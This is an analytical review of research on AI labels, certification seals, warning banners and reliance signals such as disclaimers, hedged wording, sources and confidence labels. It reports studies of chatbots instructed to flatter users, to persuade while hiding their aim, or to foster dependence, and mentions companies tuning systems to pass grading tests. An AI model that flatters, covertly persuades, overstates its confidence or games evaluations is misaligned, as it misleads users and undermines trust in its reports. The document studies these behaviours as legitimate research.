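That assumption would cause problems for a voluntary scheme. In economic theory, buyers should take a missing label as a bad sign. Makers of green products advertise their grade, which leaves only yellow and red products unlabelled. Makers of yellow products then label theirs so that buyers don't mistake them for red, and only red products remain unlabelled. Economists call this "unravelling". It fails if buyers assume that every unlabelled product is yellow. Suppose they will pay €100 extra for green, €50 for yellow and nothing for red. A company with a red product then gains €50 by leaving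 the label off, and a company with a yellow product gains nothing by paying for an audit. Only green products would carry labels, so the graded label would work as a yes-or-no seal.

Seeing a seal on one product can make people more suspicious of products without one. In the third study by de Almeida and colleagues, participants rated two systems. When one was certified, participants rated the uncertified system's competence 0.30 points lower on the seven-point scale than people who saw no seal, and their willingness to use it was 0.29 points lower. This is the reverse of the implied authenticity effect, as one would expect, because a seal marks good products and an AI label marks content people tend to doubt. But the researchers had explicitly stated that the second system had no certificate. In Pfeuffer's experiment, where the label was simply absent, people gave the product a middling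 rating.

If grades were compulsory, users would not have to guess what a missing grade means. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants. They also cite a warning from healthcare, where public report cards led some providers to select their patients. An AI company could similarly improve its grade by tuning its system to the test.

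Seals could also affect use without persuading individual users. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but acknowledges that it may not change behaviour if buyers don't care enough. The paper predicts that certification will matter commercially when purchasing rules, regulators and investors rely on it. For example, a hospital that buys only certified systems determines which AI its doctors use, even if they never look at the seal.

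## Experiments with notices and warnings inside chatbots

People usually see a certification seal before they use an AI system, but a notice inside a chatbot can stay on the screen during the conversation. The notice may simply state that the chatbot is an AI, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires, or it may warn about how the chatbot behaves.

### Warnings on a chatbot that always agrees

AI systems tend to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot also made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it.

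Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a banner could prevent this. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified, and not to suggest an apology or any other action unless asked. One group saw no banner. The others saw one of these above the chat for all eight turns:

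- "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A statement that it is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The same warning, plus a sentence saying that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, the wish to use it again by 0.11 to 0.15, and its perceived objectivity by 0.11.

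The researchers also asked people whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. A successful warning would make people less likely to think they had been in the right and more likely to think they should take one of those steps.

| Banner | Belief that one was in the right (95% interval) | Intention to make amends (95% interval) |
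|---|---|---|
| AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Agrees even when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Same warning, plus harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

None of the six changes was statistically significant. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they would care about. They would count a result as evidence that a banner didn't help only if its interval excluded a benefit that large. On making amends, the results for the plain banner and the longest warning clearly pass this test. The plain banner's result on being in the right is borderline, because its interval ends at 0.15 after rounding. The other three intervals extend to benefits of 0.17 to 0.20.

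The gap between perception and influence is therefore less clear than the paper's title suggests. The longest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the first was significant. The evidence for a gap is better for making amends, where the longest warning had almost no effect.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the results don't show what share of its influence a warning removed. If sycophancy had made people 0.3 standard deviations more certain that they were right, a warning that removed half of that effect would lower their certainty by 0.15 standard deviations, which is within the intervals for both warnings.

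Both outcomes are self-reports, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe them as behavioural. Someone who agrees that they should apologise may never do it, and the researchers didn't check. The researchers also didn't know who had been in the right. The chatbot defended everyone, including people who deserved it, so a warning that made everyone less sure of themselves would have led some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

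In *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, Marvel and Ju (2026) studied warnings about sycophancy in political discussions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju found that the warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause.

### Why a warning might not reduce the influence

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people through how it makes them feel. Neither warning detectably changed how understood, validated or cared for people felt, so the chatbot could have kept its influence even as people trusted it less. Researchers could test this by varying warmth and agreement separately. If feelings are the cause, a blunt chatbot that agrees with users should influence them less than a warm one that agrees, and warnings should work better against the blunt one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel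 more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), by some of the same researchers, did part of this by comparing agreeing and neutral chatbots with identical instructions on tone.

Alternatively, people may accept that chatbots flatter users but doubt that flattery works on *them*. To test this, researchers could compare the general warning with one about the user's own conversation, such as "This chatbot has agreed with you six times and has heard only your side." If this doubt is the problem, the second warning should work better.

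The last suggestion is that a warning makes people think they understand the system, which can lead them to rely on it more. If so, people who see the warning should rate their understanding of the chatbot higher, and a warning that reveals less about how it works should be more effective. The experiment didn't measure how well people thought they understood the chatbot.

People may also remember the chatbot's arguments after they have discounted its praise. A warning gives them a reason to doubt the chatbot's judgment that they behaved well, but it doesn't refute its arguments or supply the other person's account of what happened. Comparing a chatbot that only approves with one that also gives reasons would show how much this matters.

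In theory, a warned user should learn to discount flattery. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. If the chatbot is too sycophantic, the user soon notices and becomes sceptical. The chatbot in Ibrahim's experiment was instructed to side with every user, so its sycophancy should have been fairly easy to notice. Milder flattery would presumably be harder to detect.

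### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

A simpler explanation for why the plain AI banner did nothing is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults in late July 2026, the week before Article 50 began to apply. Each person discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for it using facts and evidence, and to hide its aim. Afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the group that saw no label, said they had talked with an AI chatbot. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one.

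The label followed the EU's design and appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But the chatbot moved people's opinions by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the label and 12.6 without it. The 90% interval for the label's effect runs from −2.0 to +2.1 points, which excludes a reduction in the chatbot's influence of more than about a sixth. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

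An AI may persuade people just as much when they mistake it for a human. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracies whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

An AI label seems to matter for emotional support. The title of a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak states its main finding: *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) similarly cites research in which people found artificial empathy convincing until they learned where it came from.

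Ibrahim and colleagues asked people whether they felt understood and cared for, citing Yin's paper for the questions. The AI banner made no detectable difference to the answers, probably because participants knew from the start that they were using a chatbot. People learn something new from such a notice only if they might otherwise think they are dealing with a human, as they might with a written message or a sales call.

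### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label along with the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to hide its aim. The chatbot moved this group's opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. People in this group also argued back more, rated the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot as less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties for it. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure caused these differences. Learning that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim might be enough to make people suspicious.

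A more general warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which chatbots mostly argued against people's political views. Before the conversation, some participants read that chatbots can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. These warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

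The 48% is an average of percentage reductions. Averaged in points, the warning reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.4-point change without a warning. The two averages weight the experiments and topics differently, so the evidence that the warning helped is stronger than the evidence that it halved the effect. The first experiment's score included one real choice, which of two charities should get a donation.

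The warning had no significant effect on general trust in AI. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people who saw the warning could still be persuaded when the chatbot was right. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. Without a message, 34.4% of people abandoned the mistaken belief completely, compared with 22.1% with it.

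DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about ChatGPT's bias, so the message can't have been accurate for both. People who read the strongest version wrote more and argued more. They were thinking harder, but to defend a mistaken belief. A warning about a chatbot's motives can therefore make people resist correction as well as manipulation.

It isn't clear why warnings would weaken political persuasion but not flattery. The persuasive chatbots often argued against what people already thought, so a warning may have given people a reason to keep their view. The flattering chatbot defended what users had already done, so taking the warning seriously would have meant thinking worse of themselves. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that disclosing the chatbot's purpose worked differently for people who already supported the policy, which counts somewhat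 against this explanation.

The results may also differ less than they appear to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, a larger benefit than any interval in Ibrahim's experiment includes. But if sycophancy has a weaker influence to begin with, a warning could halve that influence and the effect could still be too small for Ibrahim's experiment to detect.

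The timing of a warning may matter too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) compared ways of protecting people from manipulative tactics in AI conversations, with about 150 participants in five groups. Warnings that appeared at the relevant moment made people comply less often, but people didn't report noticing more manipulation. In Ibrahim's experiment, by contrast, warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot without reliably changing its influence. The *AI Watchdog* result needs repeating because the groups were small, but it is another reason not to judge a warning by what people say about the chatbot.

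### Reminders on companion chatbots

Lawmakers regulating companion chatbots have assumed that repeatedly reminding people they are talking to a machine helps. The first draft of California's bill required a notice to every user at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that. The final law kept the repeated reminders only for known minors and required those reminders to also suggest taking a break.

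To explain the reasons for the bill, the California Legislature's analysis describes the chatbots as potentially addictive and cites a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to one. It also quotes OpenAI's report that people testing its voice model had used language suggesting a bond, such as "This is our last day together." The lawmakers reason that people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it isn't human.

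*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides evidence that dependence is a problem. It compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user to chatbots that avoided one. For every 23 people who used the relationship-seeking kind, one more person showed signs of dependence, which meant wanting the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

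Evidence that reminding people a chatbot isn't human would help is less direct. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play a game for three weeks. The study links Replika's effects on people's social lives to how humanlike they thought it was. If seeing the chatbot as human causes those effects, a reminder might weaken them. But people who see a chatbot as humanlike may differ from others in many ways, including how much they want company, and a reminder may not change how humanlike it seems.

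Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding users a chatbot isn't human could fail or do harm. They pointed to studies in which people knew their companion was a machine and still became strongly attached to it, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Some people confide in a chatbot *because* it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding increases attachment, so a reminder could make the attachment stronger.

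Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry about people who have nobody else to talk to. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because they had nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that a reminder at such a moment could deepen someone's isolation and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They suggest that reminders may need to pause during emotionally intense conversations, whereas California's rule schedules them at fixed intervals.

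These are arguments for a trial, and none of the experiments on AI labels can replace one. Their participants had a single conversation, usually about politics or a quarrel, and most were not lonely teenagers who regularly used a particular chatbot. A useful trial would randomly assign regular users of companion apps to get reminders or not, follow them for months, and record their hours of use, their contact with other people and their distress. It would also have to count how many reminders people saw, because someone who chats for an hour every evening might never get a reminder that is due every three hours, depending on how the operator defines a continuing conversation.

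Developers could also change the chatbot itself. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer other perspectives or ask questions before taking the user's side. In April 2026, the California Legislature considered a bill that would have required operators to prevent "overly sycophantic responses" to children, whether or not the children had been warned about them.

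## Experiments that score reliance on right and wrong AI answers

Nobody could tell which of Ibrahim's participants were right in their quarrels, and therefore which of them should have resisted the flattering chatbot. Other researchers avoid this problem by asking questions with known answers. They show people AI advice that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and count how often people follow each kind.

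Counting both kinds shows whether a signal has improved people's judgement or only made them distrust the AI in general.

Some researchers ask participants for an answer both before and after showing the advice, and look only at cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. This makes participants think about the question first, which many chatbot users don't do. Other researchers show the question and the AI's answer together, which is closer to ordinary use but measures only agreement.

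In most of these experiments, half of the AI's answers are wrong. That gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but it also makes caution more useful than it would be with a more accurate AI.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three signals directly. Their 400 American participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer they saw advice prepared with OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for being right. A control group saw the plain advice. Each of the other groups saw one of these versions:

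- advice ending with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem";
- advice with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work out the conclusion.

The table shows the results for the logic questions when the participant's first answer differed from the AI's.

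| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% |

Without a signal, people were only slightly more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice. Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced overreliance, and the disclaimer's effect was borderline significant. But people who saw highlighting or implied answers also seem to have rejected more right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns, from 1.17 to 1.62.

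The evidence that the simplest signal worked best is thin. The accuracy figures imply that each group had only about 50 cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, so the estimates are imprecise. The disclaimer's five-point gain in how often people followed right advice has a 95% interval of roughly −13 to +23 points, and the 14-point loss from highlighting has an interval of about −33 to +5. Bo and colleagues also tested the ratio 12 times, counting three ways of scoring the estimates, and found one significant improvement, which could easily be due to chance.

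No group's final answers were significantly more accurate than the control group's. One reason is that switching from one wrong answer to another counts as overreliance but doesn't lower accuracy. Across all groups, 36% of first answers and 46% of final answers were right. If people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, 62% of final answers would have been right.

In the jar task, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess. People in the control group moved at least slightly towards 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad. When the researchers left the final calculation out of the advice, so that people had to do it themselves, these figures fell to 67% and 57%. Many people evidently didn't think the calculation was worth doing, whether the advice was good or bad. None of the signals significantly improved the ratio of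 good to bad advice followed here.

Highlighting reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, so its net effect depends on how often the AI is right. On the logic questions, it prevented 18 mistakes for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and caused 14 for every 100 pieces of right advice. If those figures are accurate, highlighting helps only when the AI is right in fewer than 56% of its disagreements with the user. For implied answers, the limit is about 70%. A good AI advising a non-expert will often exceed both limits.

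The signals did little to make people's confidence more accurate. Across all groups, confidence on the logic questions rose more after people wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. When each group was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only with highlighting. The disclaimer did better in one respect, because people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when the answer was wrong. On the jar estimates, only people who saw implied answers gained significantly more confidence after good decisions than after bad ones.

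Highlighting may have done poorly because it relied on the language model's probability for each word, which measures how predictable the word was, not whether the sentence is true. A model that could equally well have written "sofa" or "couch" gives each a lower probability, although either would be correct. Participants had a key to the colours but no explanation of how the researchers had chosen the words. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and said it gave them less confidence. In an earlier experiment on searching for information, which Bo and colleagues cite, highlighting reduced overreliance, so it may work better when the doubtful words are the facts that people need.

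### General warnings and specific ones

Other research on general warnings makes the disclaimer's success on the logic questions look less convincing. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public or their staff, and found that general warnings about errors had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, countermeasures that focused on the source of the information made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI misinformation.

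Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better. In an experiment covering three kinds of task, they helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. If a travel company told customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong, they would know what to check and could accept its other answers. But the company would first have to find out where its chatbot fails.

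The review also separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. It explains that researchers know little about how warnings fail because nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. If a warning has no effect, the user may not have become suspicious, may have been suspicious but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error, and each failure calls for a different remedy. None of the studies compared how carefully people check answers on different subjects, so researchers also don't know whether people already take more care over, for example, a drug dose than a shop's opening hours.

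Few of the 18 studies involved an organisation's own chatbot. People might check such a chatbot less because they assume the organisation takes responsibility for its answers. The organisation may be legally required to do so. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

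### "I'm not sure, but"

An AI can also express doubt within the answer. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 404 people, using eight yes-or-no medical questions. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. In two groups, the researchers added doubt to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could click on the AI's sources or search the internet.

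| | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not asked |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person raised participants' accuracy by nine percentage points. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because they followed fewer wrong answers. A rough calculation from the published averages supports this explanation, since the share of wrong answers they followed fell from about 67% to 52%, while the share for right answers stayed above 90%.

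This is a much better result than general distrust would produce. The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but participants could look things up. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. A signal that can't identify errors can therefore still help if it prompts people to check and checking is easy.

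People in that group were about as accurate on the AI's confident answers (73.6%) as on its doubtful ones (75.7%). The occasional "I'm not sure" may have made them more careful about all its answers. That caution would be less useful with an AI that was nearly always right. Even with this help, they did no better than people who had no AI, though this AI was wrong half the time and so of limited use.

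The impersonal wording had smaller effects, and none of its differences from the control group were significant. But the two groups that saw expressions of doubt didn't differ significantly in accuracy either, so this doesn't prove that the first-person wording works better. People were significantly less willing to use the AI when it said "I'm not sure" than when it expressed doubt impersonally, so a company that adopts the first-person wording may lose customers to a rival whose chatbot sounds certain.

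People rely on an AI's answer much more when its wording is more confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer after different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little, but the overall range is far too wide to be chance.

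### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, which might help people spot mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 Americans and a fictional AI called Theta. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

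The last two columns give the share of questions people would answer correctly if they followed the AI's right and wrong answers at these rates. The second-to-last column uses Theta's actual accuracy, and the last uses a hypothetical accuracy of 90%.

| Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Score if the AI is right 50% of the time | Score if the AI is right 90% of the time |
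|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. The wrong explanations were as fluent as the right ones, and people rated them equally good. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. People followed more right answers than wrong ones only when the answers came with sources.

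The researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so people followed more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the AI's answer. This makes the experiment a hard test and limits what the last column can show. People would probably follow more right answers on easier questions or with an AI they knew to be accurate. Still, the column shows that the best design depends on how accurate the AI is. Sources alone did best when half the answers were wrong, but explanations would help more with an accurate AI because there would be many more right answers to accept.

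Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only half. People still followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions occurred naturally, so other features of those three questions may have contributed to the difference. Software that pointed out contradictions might lead fewer people to accept such answers, but the experiment didn't test any.

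Links to sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Many of the people shown these links had not opened them.

### How rarely people open sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one every time they had the chance. Overall, participants opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that had any.

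When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the sources unopened and 20% when there were none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful, and even they got most of these questions wrong. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which popular AI search tools often gave inaccurate sources or made claims that their sources didn't support.

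People may also exaggerate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, participants clicked on links for 31% to 35% of the answers but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as reading the sources. One participant assumed that an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

People seem to check the evidence more often when it is easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Two documents that the AI had used were in boxes on the same page, and each opened with one click. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

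People used 73% of the fact-checker's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, a larger gap than on the LSAT questions or with Theta. Some of this gap is due to the task. Instead of using a verdict, participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any. They also had little to do on the page but look at the evidence, which the instructions described as reasonably reliable. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they improved people's choices.

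It did randomly vary the explanations. Among people who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw one. Yet the explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts. For many people, an explanation apparently replaced reading the evidence. That saves time if the explanation is faithful to the documents, but people who skip the documents are the least likely to notice when it isn't.

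People who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less, so a link to a source may help these users least, even though they need it most.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label, such as "high confidence", takes less effort to use than a source. Its value depends on *calibration*, meaning that the AI expresses more confidence when it is more likely to be right. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when calibration fails. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a scripted AI. The AI was right on ten puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low.

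The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five. People's accuracy rose after they saw the AI's advice, by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with misleading labels (0 to 4).

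Fregosi and colleagues report people's errors as ratios, which translate roughly into these percentages:

| First answer and advice | Ended up wrong, AI's confidence high | Ended up wrong, AI's confidence low |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | About a third | About one in eight |
| Person wrong, AI right | Just over a third | More than 80% |

High-confidence labels led people to accept more wrong advice, and low-confidence labels led them to reject more right advice. Only eight of the 15 high and low labels were helpful, so someone who realized this would have almost entirely ignored them. The puzzles also differed between the conditions and came in a fixed order, so differences in their difficulty may explain some of the contrast.

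People are bad at noticing that an AI's confidence is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised the problem. That group misused the AI's advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the group with a well-calibrated AI. Users can't be expected to correct for bad calibration themselves, so the developer has to calibrate the AI well.

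Even accurate labels are easy to misuse. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and labels 18 of its right answers and 8 of its wrong ones as low confidence. The low-confidence answers are wrong 31% of the time, compared with under 3% for the rest. They are worth checking, but someone who rejected them all would lose 18 right answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. The low-confidence results in the puzzle experiment suggest that many people would do something close to this. A label that recommends checking the answer might work better than one that only states a level of confidence.

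Developers also have a reason to make their AI sound confident. Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale). Good calibration raised the rating much less, from 2.09 to 2.21.

### Making people decide first

All these signals leave the user free to accept an answer without thinking. *Cognitive forcing* designs try to prevent that, for example by asking for the user's own decision before showing the AI's. Research on such designs for AI largely follows an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which Blanchard and colleagues include in their review. Participants made decisions about nutrition with an AI that sometimes gave wrong suggestions. Forcing people to engage reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

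People with less "need for cognition", meaning enjoyment of effortful thinking, gained less from being forced to think. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that these people are more likely to overrely on AI.

Later experiments show that people who decide first still often follow wrong advice. Bo and colleagues made everyone answer before seeing the advice, and the control group still followed 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. No group saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much answering first helped. Implied answers forced people to do extra work, which nearly doubled the time they spent on the jar advice relative to their first guess. More time didn't reliably lead to better decisions, since the disclaimer added hardly any time and had the best result on the logic questions.

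Paying people for correct answers doesn't eliminate overreliance on AI either. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a 2026 study in which people who saw wrong AI advice answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Payment raised the 9% only to 16%. Lack of effort therefore doesn't explain all overreliance, and a stronger incentive wouldn't fully correct it.

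Requiring users to give their own answer before they see the AI's also suits some tasks better than others. A doctor can form an opinion about a scan first, but someone who asks a chatbot when a treaty was signed usually has no opinion. They would probably type in a guess just to see the chatbot's answer, or switch to another chatbot.

### The signals compared

The next table lists the signals with comparable figures. Changes are in percentage points relative to the same advice without the signal, except in the last row, which compares low confidence with high.

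| Signal and its content | When it appears | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Cost | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer: verify this answer | On every answer | +5 | −12 | Rated less helpful | Bo and colleagues |
| Highlighting: the model found these words improbable | On some words in an answer | −14 | −18 | More time; rated less accurate and helpful | Bo and colleagues |
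| Implied answer: reasons without a conclusion | On every answer | −8 | −19 | More time; rated less helpful | Bo and colleagues |
| First-person doubt: "I'm not sure, but" | On a random half of answers | About +3 | About −15 | Less willingness to use the AI | Kim and colleagues (2024) |
| Explanation: reasons for the answer | With the answer | +11 | +5 | More confidence in wrong answers | Kim and colleagues (2025) |
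| Sources: links to evidence | Below the answer | +6 | −10 | 11 to 30 seconds more per question | Kim and colleagues (2025) |
| Low confidence label | On answers the AI marks as doubtful | Much lower | Lower | Rated less useful | Fregosi and colleagues |

The rows come from different tasks, so a gap of a few points between them means little. The disclaimer and highlighting figures cover only the logic questions, and neither signal did as well with the jars. The evidence for sources is stronger than for the disclaimer, because the experiment was larger for each comparison and the difference between right and wrong answers was clearly significant. But the result depended on the sources being accurate, and most people didn't open them.

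The AI answers in these experiments are also old. The medical answers date from 2023, and those for the jars, the LSAT and Theta came from GPT-4o or tools built on it. Warren and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a fairly small open model. The models' age matters less than it would in a test of AI accuracy, because the researchers fixed the advice and its error rate in advance. It matters more for the kind of mistakes users see, since a newer model may contradict itself less often, which would leave fewer visible clues when it is wrong. Links have also become more common. In the summer of 2024, ChatGPT gave no sources for any of Theta's questions, even with web browsing switched on, so Kim and colleagues had to get sources from the search tool Perplexity.

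Each participant in these experiments saw at most 20 pieces of advice. Bo and colleagues showed their disclaimer four times and warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with other repeated alarms. They suggest showing it only where errors are especially likely, which would make it a warning about particular answers instead of a general disclaimer.

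## Field data on engagement and purchases after AI disclosure

Platforms and companies record ordinary choices, such as which posts people liked, which projects they funded and which sales calls ended in a purchase. These records show what people do when they learn that AI was involved, but rarely whether they chose well. Experiments with right and wrong answers can show that, but their participants have little at stake.

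### Fewer likes on TikTok

TikTok gives creators a switch to declare AI content when they post. It first asked them to disclose anything that AI had wholly generated or significantly edited, according to Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. By May 2024 it required labels on realistic AI images, audio and video, Fortune (2024) reports.

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared audience responses to TikTok posts before and after disclosure became mandatory. The 2026 version (Carney et al.) combines this comparison with eight preregistered experiments. The TikTok data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Disclosure lowered likes by 7% to 8% and a combined measure of engagement by about 7%.

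The TikTok data alone can't prove that the label caused the drop. Creators choose when to use AI, and if they use it on days when they are short of ideas, those posts might do worse with or without a label. Comparing each creator's posts with their earlier ones would remove differences between creators, but not differences between posts. The experiments also found lower engagement, and they don't have this problem because the researchers decided who saw a disclosure. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size on TikTok.

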